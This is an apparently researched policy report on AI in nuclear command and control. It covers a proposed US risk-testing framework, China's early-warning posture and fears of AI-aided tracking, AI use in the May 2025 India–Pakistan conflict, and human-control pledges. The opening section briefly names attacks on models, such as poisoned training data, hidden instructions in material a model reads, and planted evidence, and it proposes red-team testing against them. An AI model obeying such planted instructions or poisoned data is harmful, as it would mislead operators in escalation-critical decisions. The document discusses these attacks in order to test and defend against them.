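The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard way of testing for problems like these. It would cover both nuclear command and the laboratories that maintain the warheads, with stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation. The memo, by a fellow on the federation's AI safety programme, concentrates on three risks:

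- Confabulation, in which a model confidently presents something false. Testers would measure how often this happens under many realistic conditions, using data like those the system would handle in service. Some of these would have to be secret.
- Automation bias. Testers would put the system in front of real operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and see how well they catch its errors.
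- Attacks on the software, such as poisoned training data or hidden instructions in the material that a model reads. A team playing the enemy would try these on both the system and its operators.

Testing with operators is the most valuable part, because it is the easiest to skip and the hardest to speed up. To be 95% confident that crews overlook fewer than 1% of the software's serious errors, testers would need about 300 trials in a row in which the crew caught the error. At two realistic trials a day, that takes 150 days. A department that replaced its model every 30 days would go through five models in that time, and the results for the first might not apply to the fifth. Testing more crews in parallel would help. Keeping an older model in nuclear work while the rest of the military adopts newer ones would also help, but this would require an exception to Hegseth's rule that nobody should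 be working with models that are "months or years old".

The proposal would have Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the defence research agency DARPA and the agency responsible for the warheads write the framework. DARPA and the Chief Digital and AI Office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the nuclear arsenal and currently has no members chosen for their knowledge of AI. This is sensible because the people who know nuclear weapons and the people who know how AI fails mostly work in different places. But the memo sets no pass mark, and it doesn't cover whether a model's advice tends towards escalation, which a check for false statements would miss.

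The weakest point in the memo's proposal is who would run the tests. The memo gives the job to Strategic Command and the Chief Digital and AI Office, because the AI office already handles testing and oversight of algorithms. That was a natural choice when Cotton still led Strategic Command. Since January 2026, however, the AI office has been under orders to act as a "wartime" office, remove obstacles and report every month on how fast its projects deploy AI. That makes it badly placed to tell a nuclear commander that a system needs another six months of tests. The independent testing office would be a better choice, if it had the staff.

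## China's early-warning forces and its fear of American AI

China has published nothing like Hegseth's strategy for its own nuclear forces, so outsiders rely on satellite photographs, American intelligence reports and Chinese technical journals. These sources make a good case that China is preparing to launch on warning, which would give it a reason to want software that can assess an attack within minutes. Chinese analysts also worry in the journals that American AI could find China's missiles. But there is almost no public evidence about what AI China has put into its nuclear command, or whether fear of the United States influenced those decisions.

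### From absorbing an attack to firing before it lands

For decades China planned to retaliate only after a nuclear attack. Cunningham (2020) describes a command system built for this purpose. The top leaders kept strict control, the forces stored warheads separately from missiles, and the only early warning came from radars on Chinese soil. False alarms mattered little, because nobody intended to fire before a weapon had exploded. But a big enough first strike might have left China with nothing to retaliate with.

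China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 620 today, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600 in July. Since 2020 China has also built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. These missiles use solid propellant, so crews don't have to fuel them before launch.

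The Pentagon uses the term "early warning counterstrike" for China's new posture, a version of launch on warning. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), its latest yearly assessment for Congress, the Department of War judges that China probably made progress towards this in 2024. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars then detect the missiles from thousands of kilometres away and can probably confirm the satellite warning.

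The posture also requires missiles ready to fire. China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos, and in December 2024 it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. According to War on the Rocks, Russia has helped China with early warning.

The reported detection times are close to the American ones on Blair's schedule, but they cover only the first steps. Nobody outside China knows how long it takes to reach Xi Jinping, get a decision and send the order. Suppose an American submarine in the western Pacific fired a missile that took 15 minutes to arrive, and Chinese crews needed five minutes to receive and carry out an order. An alert at minute four would leave six minutes to confirm the attack, reach Xi and get his decision.

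China has not confirmed that it has this posture, even in its November 2025 white paper on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. But Chinese military textbooks suggest that it does, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also thinks China is probably adopting the posture. Nobody knows, though, how much checking Beijing will require or who else could give the order.

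China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning is compatible with that promise as long as the warning is true. If the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

Automated assessment looks attractive because the new posture would give officers only minutes to tell an attack from a space launch or a faulty satellite. Under the old posture, they could take hours to work out what had happened. Like American advocates of AI, Chinese experts surveyed in China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* argue that it could weed out false warnings and give leaders more time.

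As in the American case, AI would save little time, because by the Pentagon's figures only about two and a half minutes pass between detection and the alert. Better judgement about whether an alarm is real would help more, but one of the Chinese experts warns that a shortage of good training data could make AI unreliable in nuclear systems.

A leader who trusted the rest of the force to survive an attack would have less reason to rush a launch decision. Unlike silos, mobile launchers and submarines can survive by hiding, but the main Chinese worry about American AI is that it might help find them.

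### How AI could expose a hidden arsenal

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile out of its garage and fires it from another location. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has about 28 mobile launchers for the DF-41, an intercontinental missile, in addition to those for other types of missile.

To find such a truck, the United States would have to combine several weak clues. A photograph may show a vehicle of about the right length, but clouds, darkness or a tarpaulin can hide it. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, though their images are harder to interpret. Receivers that pick up radio signals may roughly locate a military unit without showing what it is doing. Machine learning could go through far more of this material than human analysts can, match clues by time and place, and predict a launcher's next stop from its unit's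 past movements.

Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, summarises a 2025 article in which the Chinese scholars Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argue that the United States could use AI to detect China's launchers on land and at sea and destroy them with precise long-range weapons, conventional or nuclear. AI would also give American missile defences more accurate warning, helping them stop the missiles that survived.

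A conventional strike on China's nuclear forces would be especially difficult for Beijing. An American president might be more willing to order one than a nuclear strike, and China would then have to choose between losing much of its deterrent and breaking its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

The fear about missile defences has become more concrete since January 2025, when President Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan to expand American air and missile defences significantly. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior American officers see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system. AI suits this task in some ways, because the system has only minutes to match interceptors to missiles, and a mistake would more often waste an interceptor than start a war. But a Chinese planner has reason to worry about a better defence even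 if its software is safe.

Better American tracking and missile defences are much worse for China together than separately, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose China has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, an American strike destroys 80% of the launchers it finds, and American defences have only enough interceptors to stop a fixed number of missiles.

| Invented case | Launchers found | Destroyed | Missiles left to fire | Most the defences can stop | Missiles that arrive |
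|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 32 | 68 | 20 | 48 |
| Better tracking | 90 | 72 | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Better defences | 40 | 32 | 68 | 40 | 28 |
| Both | 90 | 72 | 28 | 40 | 0 |
| Both, but half the "launchers" found are decoys | 45 | 36 | 64 | 40 | 24 |

With both improvements, no missile gets through, because the strike leaves few enough for the interceptors to stop. That assumes every interceptor works, which a real attacker could not count on. Eight missiles would also be plenty by China's traditional standard. Zhang quotes Mao Zedong telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Still, a government building missiles to last for decades has to consider how American tracking and defences might improve.

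### Why the launchers are hard to find

Decoys are one of the cheapest ways for China to counter American AI, since they could be little more than inflatable copies. In the example, they raise the number of missiles that arrive from 0 back to 24. Better software might learn to recognise a particular decoy, but China could then change the design.

Timing is a bigger problem for the attacker. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres when the missile arrives. Roads narrow the search, but the attacker would still have to keep tracking the launcher and send corrections to the missile in flight.

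American software would also have to find nearly all the launchers at once. Suppose it had a 90% chance of locating each of the 28 DF-41 launchers at a given moment, independently of the others. It would locate all 28 only about 5% of the time, and on average it would miss nearly three. Even at 99%, it would miss at least one about a quarter of the time. Each DF-41 can carry up to three warheads, so a single missed launcher could destroy three American cities.

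Chinese writers disagree about how serious the threat is. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy so much of China's nuclear force that only the attacker would be sure to survive. A more sceptical 2020 article in a Chinese journal argued that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy reinforced silos, have less range than ballistic missiles, and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves and other remote places. Drones and their software have improved a lot since then, but the mountains still provide as much cover.

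Submarines are even harder to find. If an underwater drone could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, a navy would need more than 12,000 drones to cover a million square kilometres of ocean, but only ten to monitor a strait 100 kilometres wide. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why Chinese writers who take underwater drones seriously talk about watching narrow passages, and why sceptics say no navy could deploy enough drones for the open sea.

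China can partly avoid the narrow passages with longer-range missiles. On 6 July 2026 one of its submarines fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. A missile with that range, fired from waters near China, could hit Hawaii or Alaska but not the rest of the United States. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon estimates that China has already replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3.

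China is also developing the kind of tracking it fears. Yuan cites a study that found Beijing had placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, aiming to eventually track American submarines around the world. The United States has 14 missile submarines to China's six, so it relies on them more than China does.

Hacking would avoid many of these obstacles, because an attacker that could cut off the launchers would not need to find them. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology warned in 2021 that AI-assisted cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons, especially if they relied on launch on warning. AI has become far better at hacking since then, so this worry deserves more weight now.

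AI is unlikely to soon let the United States find almost all of China's mobile launchers and submarines at once. But Beijing can't see how well the American software works, and assuming that it works badly would be a large risk.

### Chinese writing about AI in nuclear command

The most detailed study of how China might check a warning is Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026). They read Chinese-language technical papers and found plenty of work on false alarms. For example, researchers connected with the Chinese air force's early-warning academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them.

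They also found several papers on combining readings from many sensors, often with machine learning, to judge whether an object is a ballistic missile. One came from people at a missile test complex in Xinjiang.

Combining the readings reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and can keep the system working if a sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the combined result may not know whether a satellite and a radar each detected a missile or one of them produced a strong false signal. The American practice of seeking confirmation from two kinds of sensor depends on keeping their readings separate.

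Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no firm rule requiring such confirmation, because it puts speed first and prefers technical fixes to procedures that would slow a launch. They cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main worry was failing to detect something real. American military analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, the head of an office in the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

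This evidence is suggestive but doesn't fully support the conclusion. Engineers writing in technical journals tend to propose technical fixes, and China would probably keep secret any rule about confirming an attack. The Pentagon thinks China's radars can probably confirm a satellite warning, so China seems to have the equipment for a second check. Richter and Tom admit they can't judge with high confidence. They would think a rule more likely if they found separate assessments for each type of sensor, signs that officers treat the combined answer only as advice, or Chinese leaders talking more about false alarms.

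The praise for the office head is perhaps the most worrying detail, since it suggests that the Rocket Force rewards people for giving up safeguards to gain speed. But the seriousness of the change depends greatly on whether the office head removed a redundant password or a check that an order was genuine, and nobody outside has said which it was.

In an older and clearer case of cutting a test under pressure, China rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before the proof test, following border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969. Zhang describes this as part of a shift in focus towards the Soviet threat, so it is some of the better evidence that competition can lower nuclear safety standards. However, the decision concerned a warhead rather than a command system, and China made it soon after fighting a much stronger neighbour.

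Poor quality can also have domestic causes. The Department of War blames corruption in Chinese military purchasing for faulty lids on missile silos. In March 2024 one of China's top generals criticised suppliers for low-quality equipment and complained of false reports to the military leadership. If reports on tests of warning software were also false, Chinese leaders might trust the software too much, regardless of what the United States did.

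Chinese writers sound much like American ones on automated launch. In 2021, the *PLA Daily* warned against automated retaliation, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. In 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system.

Chinese writers also see that an enemy could exploit AI that only gives advice. An enemy who knew which evidence a model relied on could hide or plant that evidence. Fake videos of a country's leaders might also end up in another country's intelligence reports.

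This evidence shows what interests Chinese specialists, but little about what the military has installed. Several of the papers on combining sensor data date from 2017 to 2021, before today's language models. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* says that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the Chinese military has adopted AI, and that Chinese military researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant goal. Kania (2024), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, finds early signs of Chinese interest in AI for nuclear warning, decision support and targeting. She also argues that some new technologies could make Beijing more confident in its command system, which might be stabilising.

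It is also unclear whether the leadership listens to these writers. Cheng cites doubts about how much influence nuclear experts have under Xi's centralised rule. Because China restricts discussion of nuclear matters, leaders probably tolerate the views that get published, but this does not show that they have decided to buy anything.

### Secrecy and planning for the worst

Secrecy protects a smaller arsenal by leaving an attacker unsure what it has missed. In the invented example, suppose the United States believed China had 100 launchers when it had 150. A strike that destroyed 72 of the known launchers would leave 78, and 38 missiles would arrive even against the better defences. Half-empty silo fields offer similar protection because an attacker who could not tell which of the 320 silos held missiles would have to target them all.

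China may have a reason to hide its safeguards. If it announced that it would not fire without radar confirmation, an attacker might destroy the radars first to delay China's response.

Secrecy also makes American officials more suspicious. Cheng finds that some have assumed the worst, including that China has abandoned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and wants an arsenal as large as America's. Cheng considers both possible but not the most likely reading of the evidence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that the Pentagon's projection of more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 depends on choices outsiders can't see, such as how many silos China will fill and how many warheads each missile will carry. Planners tend to allow for the higher numbers because missiles and submarines take many years to build, so a country that guesses too low can't quickly correct its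 mistake.

Talks might have helped, but China suspended arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024. The Department of War reported in December 2025 that Beijing had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear risks beyond affirming human control. Beijing has since agreed to the dialogue announced in Shenzhen.

The chain from secrecy to new weapons looks roughly like this:

| | Beijing | Washington |
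|---|---|---|
| What it can't see | How well American software tracks launchers and submarines; how many missiles Golden Dome will stop | How many silos China will fill; how China will check a warning; who could order a launch |
| What it tends to assume | New American systems are meant for use against China and may work | China will pass 1,000 warheads; some officials add that it wants parity |
| What it builds | Silos, warning satellites, missiles that can get past defences | Missile defences and new nuclear forces |
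| What evidence is missing | Proof that fear of American AI changed any of these programmes | Proof that Chinese AI, as opposed to Chinese missiles, changed any of these programmes |

The timing of the Chinese build-up is evidence against American AI having caused it. Zhang argues that China came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and settled the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, about nine years before Trump announced Golden Dome. China was also working on ways to get past American missile defences well before then. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, traces its hypersonic gliders and multiple-warhead missiles to American spending on missile defence after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting such defences.

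Zhang's account is therefore much stronger evidence of the older fears of counterforce and missile defence than of a specific fear of AI, though AI may still be making those older fears worse. In an article published by a Shanghai research institute in March 2025, scholars predicted that American use of AI in nuclear command would lead China to make its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences, but this is not a government plan.

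Much of what alarmed Washington was not hidden. Analysts discovered the silo fields in 2021, and the head of Strategic Command then spoke of a "strategic breakout". Perry World House lists worry about the Chinese build-up and Russia's war in Ukraine among the main obstacles to extending New START. None of these reactions was a response to Chinese AI. Beijing's secrecy about its intentions probably made the American reaction stronger, but officials would have worried about 320 new silos even if China had explained them.

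Neither China nor the United States has said much about AI in nuclear command in its general AI policies. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) ask in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* whether this is neglect or deliberate ambiguity. The policies they examine are weak evidence for either, because China's 2025 plan for governing AI doesn't mention military uses and the American plan is mostly about economic and technological leadership.

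Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, warned that fear of falling behind could push China and the other long-established nuclear powers to adopt AI before verifying that it was reliable. The worry is plausible for China, which has new warning satellites, little time to decide and a strong rival. There is no public evidence of this happening in China, but a hurried software update in a Chinese command centre would probably not become public.

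More openness might not calm either side. Beijing would have more reason to fire early if it knew, rather than suspected, that Washington could track its launchers. If Washington admitted that it could not, it would give up the uncertainty that Cotton believes strengthens deterrence. Disclosing how each side checks a warning would be more useful, but some doubt would remain. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts worry that neither country could accurately predict what the other's AI would do in a crisis.

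## India and Pakistan: AI and short warning times

India plans its nuclear forces with both China and Pakistan in mind. In May 2025, it fought Pakistan for four days. The Indian army used AI to sort intelligence and find targets, and Indian missiles struck an air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that either country has put AI into nuclear command, but the conflict helps show how AI in conventional weapons and intelligence systems could affect nuclear decisions.

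### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and shortly after midnight on 7 May it struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. Christopher Clary's chronology *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) concludes that Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Both sides then sent drones. India aimed its drones at air-defence radars, and said it had knocked out one in Lahore on 8 May and another the following night.

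The heaviest strikes came early on 10 May. India said it hit eleven sites, most of them air bases, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads at India for the first time. The two sides agreed a ceasefire that afternoon. Several of the Indian targets were near sites linked to Pakistan's nuclear forces or could have helped to warn of an attack on them:

| Site | What happened | What remains disputed |
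|---|---|---|
| Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad | India struck it at about 2.30 a.m.; satellite images show damage | Whether India meant to threaten the nuclear headquarters nearby |
| Murid air base | India says it hit command or drone facilities | How much the damage mattered |
| Sargodha air base | India cratered the runway; repairs were visible the next day | Little |
| Kirana Hills, near Sargodha | Rumours claimed that India hit a suspected nuclear store | India denies a strike, and the evidence for one is very weak |
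| Radars at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur | India says it struck them | Clary found no commercial satellite images to confirm it |

The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), an Indian think tank, claims that the strikes on command facilities at Nur Khan and Murid left Pakistan's air force unable to operate. This is hard to reconcile with an American analyst's assessment, quoted by Clary, that the damage was not enough to disable the bases.

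Nur Khan is the most serious case. The base shares a military compound with the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, although the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. An American official quoted by The Week (2025) said that Pakistan's deepest fear was decapitation, and that the strike could have looked like a warning that India was capable of it. India certainly meant to frighten Pakistan's leaders, since its air operations chief pointedly reminded reporters how close the base was to the capital. But there is no evidence that India aimed at the nuclear headquarters.

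Five hours after the strike, Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear decisions. Three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. Clary judges that open nuclear threats were rarer than in many earlier crises between the two countries. American officials received "alarming intelligence" about the conflict before the strike on Nur Khan, so the strike can't have been the cause, and nobody has said publicly what the cause was.

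Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, warned in September 2026 that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting might hit nuclear-related infrastructure, and added that "India launched such an attack" in 2025. The claim about India is defensible only if read broadly. India did use drones that home in on radar signals, and Nur Khan might count as nuclear-related because of a nearby site. But the public evidence doesn't show that AI planned the strike on Nur Khan or that an autonomous weapon carried it out.

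### Five minutes or less

Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that ballistic missiles can fly between India and Pakistan in as little as five minutes. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile could reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay could reach Islamabad in less than six.

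According to Scientific American, a radar of the kind India bought from Israel could detect a missile and plot its course within 110 seconds of launch. If the missile takes 300 seconds to reach its target, that leaves a little over three minutes to judge whether the alarm is real, reach the prime minister, get a decision and send an order. American specialists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false. Mian and colleagues found that satellites would provide about as much warning as radar, which would at best be enough time to confirm the signal. Any response before impact would have to be "predetermined and automatic".

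Launch on warning is so impractical over the short distances between India and Pakistan that both governments have good reason to give up on it and rely on retaliating after an attack. If they do, using AI to save thirty seconds of analysis would help them very little. The short flight times therefore don't show that India and Pakistan need AI in nuclear command more than the United States does. They are a stronger argument for protecting leaders, weapons and communications than for speeding up the warning.

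Cruise missiles leave even less time. The BrahMos, which India makes with Russia, flies at about three times the speed of sound and can reach Pakistan in two to five minutes, according to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*. Pakistan's slower cruise missiles take ten to fifteen minutes to reach India.

An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, quoted by NDTV, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan might be nuclear. The figure is unconfirmed but physically plausible. A radar on a 20-metre mast can detect a missile flying 15 metres above flat ground only within about 35 kilometres, a distance the missile covers in 35 seconds at a kilometre a second. Airborne radar could detect it sooner.

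Faster software would not have helped Pakistan determine whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead, because radar can't detect the type of warhead. CISS, a Pakistani think tank, describes the BrahMos as able to carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead and argues that this ambiguity would force Pakistan to assume the missile was nuclear-armed. India is not known to have fitted the BrahMos with a nuclear warhead, and in May 2025 Pakistan did not respond as if it had.

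### Who controls the weapons

India published an outline of its nuclear command in 2003, summarised in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026). Only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The national security adviser chairs an Executive Council that advises the Political Council and carries out its orders, and a separate military command manages the forces. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but reserves the right to use them in response to a major chemical or biological attack. It has also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, which address the same problem as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, but has not explained how they work.

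Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, because it relies on them to deter India's conventional forces as well as its nuclear ones. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 created the post of Chief of Defence Forces, held by the army chief, Asim Munir. The Week (2026), an Indian magazine, reports that he will control the arsenal and that this weakens what was left of civilian control.

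Pakistan reportedly stores its warheads separately from its missiles, according to an article published by the Arms Control Association. If that is true, it probably protects against a false alarm better than any software, because crews could not assemble and launch a weapon within five minutes. The protection would disappear if Pakistan assembled its weapons during a crisis.

India may be moving away from storing warheads separately from missiles. *South Asia's missile madness and the way forward*, an opinion article in The Express Tribune, points out that India's Agni-P missile comes in a sealed canister, which makes it possible to keep the warhead attached. It is not publicly known whether India does this in peacetime.

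### What AI did in the conflict

The fullest account of India's military AI comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who used to run the army's information systems. In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he describes about 23 applications that together gave commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. AI tools combined data from many sensors, assessed threats and reviewed the last three hours of fighting. One application produced weather forecasts that helped artillery hit distant targets. Another used 26 years of data to identify and track Pakistani sensors, and Sahni put its accuracy at over 90%. He said humans remained in the loop throughout.

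ThePrint reports a general's claim that Indian-made software was 94% accurate in locating equipment such as a gun or missile unit at the border. The figure is difficult to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct answer, and the general has an obvious interest in the software's success. The figure is also weak evidence of India's ability to find nuclear missiles. Software that recognises equipment by its signals would have difficulty finding a launcher that emits none, and a unit at the border is much easier to watch than one hidden deep inside Pakistan.

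A commentary in South Asian Voices (2026) claims that AI targeting was used to strike major cities and military installations. Sahni's account supports the narrower conclusion that AI helped the army find targets and aim its artillery. He did not say that AI chose the air bases struck on 10 May.

South Asian Voices notes that fewer public details are available about Pakistan's operational use of AI than about India's. Pakistan's air force has set up AI research centres, and in February 2026 it held an exercise built around AI, cyber operations and drones working alongside crewed aircraft.

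There is one small piece of evidence about safety standards. According to News Arena India, Sahni said that developers modified an intelligence application "in record time" during the fighting to suit its various users. Such changes would be hard to test properly in a four-day conflict, but he did not say that anyone skipped a test, and he named better testing as a priority. He also said that a language model the army was planning for itself would be fully working within six months, after testing and validation.

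Saalman finds signs of AI in the production of Indian missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, in image processing for Rafale fighters and perhaps in the systems that manage nuclear vessels. Saalman finds no official evidence of AI in warning or launch decisions. Khan (2026) likewise writes in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* that AI is "not yet running nuclear launch systems" in either country.

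The absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because India's official silence reveals little either way. A 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman says Indian envoys have refused to discuss the subject.

### How a conventional strike becomes a nuclear problem

Khan argues that AI can affect nuclear stability without being part of nuclear command. For example, Pakistan's radars detect aircraft and missiles whether they carry conventional or nuclear weapons. If Indian software located these radars from their signals, and drones then destroyed them to clear a path for conventional missiles, India would see this as the safest way to hit an air base. But Pakistan would take it as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, and would have lost some of the sensors that could show otherwise.

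India's government celebrates the first half of this sequence. Its Press Information Bureau says the air force jammed Pakistan's air defences and completed its mission in 23 minutes.

AI mostly adds speed. In May 2025 India reported destroying one radar on 8 May and another the next night, which gave Pakistani commanders time to see that India was not targeting the nuclear arsenal. If software let India find and strike a dozen radars in an hour, Pakistani commanders would have to guess India's intentions during the attack.

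Shared bases and aircraft cause a similar problem. India's Rafales fly conventional missions but can also carry nuclear weapons, so a Pakistani strike meant to stop air raids could destroy part of India's nuclear force. Losing communications may be the most dangerous case. Leaders who lose contact with their forces can't easily tell whether the cause is jamming or a decapitation strike, and Khan fears that they would act quickly rather than risk paralysis.

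The May 2025 conflict is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. India attacked radars and struck close to a nuclear headquarters, and within hours both governments wanted to stop. Accuracy probably helped, since a missile that missed Nur Khan air base by a kilometre might have hit that headquarters. Better targeting software could reduce such accidents, especially if it marked the places to avoid. But this was one short conflict, and American diplomats helped to end it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that Indian planners now favour deeper air strikes that stay below the nuclear threshold, which would test Pakistan's restraint again.

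People may also remain suspicious after a truthful explanation. In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan, and India said the launch was a mistake. Pakistan's leaders accepted this, but Shireen Mazari, a minister at the time, told Dawn that she considered it a deliberate test of Pakistan's defences and response time. The episode did not involve AI, but it somewhat supports the claim that opacity adds risk. If an AI-guided weapon went astray, India would find it even harder to prove that this was an accident.

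### Two rivalries

Khan writes that Pakistan's army is investing in AI-assisted surveillance, cyber capabilities and drones primarily to counter India's growing technological advantage. This supports the claim that rivalry speeds adoption, but only for conventional forces, and she does not identify a programme that Pakistan brought forward because of an Indian one.

India's motives are more mixed. Sahni said the army's AI tools were not directed at any particular country and would be available on all of India's borders. When reporters asked about China's AI, he said India was keeping up with developments. China is also involved in India's rivalry with Pakistan, which used Chinese fighters and missiles in May 2025. Sethi (2024), in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, writes that China has helped Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes and that India regards China with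 suspicion.

India would have to move a division of troops away from the Chinese border before using it against Pakistan, but it can use copies of the same targeting program on both borders at once. Pakistan therefore has to take account of software that India may have built mainly with China in mind, which makes it hard for India to reassure Pakistan.

Some of the adoption would probably happen without either rivalry. Clary reports that the Indian army studied the war in Ukraine and the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan when preparing its drone defences, and any army could have learned the same lessons. An opinion article in The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, describes both countries as following the United States and China, which suggests that imitation as well as fear drives adoption.

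*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern as Saltini, that fear of falling behind could push states to put AI into their nuclear forces. Pakistan has cheaper ways to respond to Indian surveillance than adopting AI, such as moving its launchers more often or assembling its weapons earlier in a crisis. It is also moving part of its deterrent to sea. It has tested a cruise missile for submarines, and the first of a new class of submarine entered service in April 2026. Submarines would be harder for Indian software to find, but if they carried nuclear missiles on patrol, Pakistan could no longer store those warheads separately from the missiles.

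## Human-control pledges and the problem of checking them

India, Russia, Israel and North Korea have no clear official position on AI in nuclear command, according to Su and colleagues, who compared government statements in 2025. The United States, Britain, France and China have promised to keep humans in control, but their promises differ in scope, and none gives other governments a way to check that it is being kept.

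### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Satellite warnings and briefings both inform a president's decision, so on a natural reading of "informing", the promise also covers the warning centre. But no government has fully explained which actions it considers critical.

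Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It covers only that decision, so China would still keep its promise if software detected an attack, judged it to be real and recommended one response, which Xi then approved. The statement matters mainly because two rivals made it together.

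Russia has made no comparable promise about AI, though its nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. In UN discussions of autonomous conventional weapons, Russia argued that it was inappropriate to talk about "meaningful" control or about forms and degrees of human involvement. In the same discussions, Pakistan instead proposed restrictions on such weapons and a national mechanism to investigate failures, but its proposal did not cover nuclear command.

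| Commitment | Who made it | What humans should control | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty conference paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision | Which actions are critical |
| Leaders' statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warnings, options, plans and the sending of orders |
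| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 states | The whole nuclear command system | What counts as control or oversight |
| Nuclear ban treaty conference, December 2026 | 75 states that reject nuclear weapons | All nuclear weapons | How to persuade the nine states that have them |

The 2022 promise has survived a change of American president. Britain, France and the Trump administration reaffirmed it in a joint statement in October 2025. This is modest evidence that the promise reflects a settled preference among American officials rather than just one president's views.

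### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico took the subject to the United Nations in 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), General Assembly resolution 80/23, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice and to tell other governments about them voluntarily, as far as national security allows. Like nearly all General Assembly resolutions, it is not legally binding.

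The Assembly passed the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan presumably abstained. The earlier vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee was similar, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

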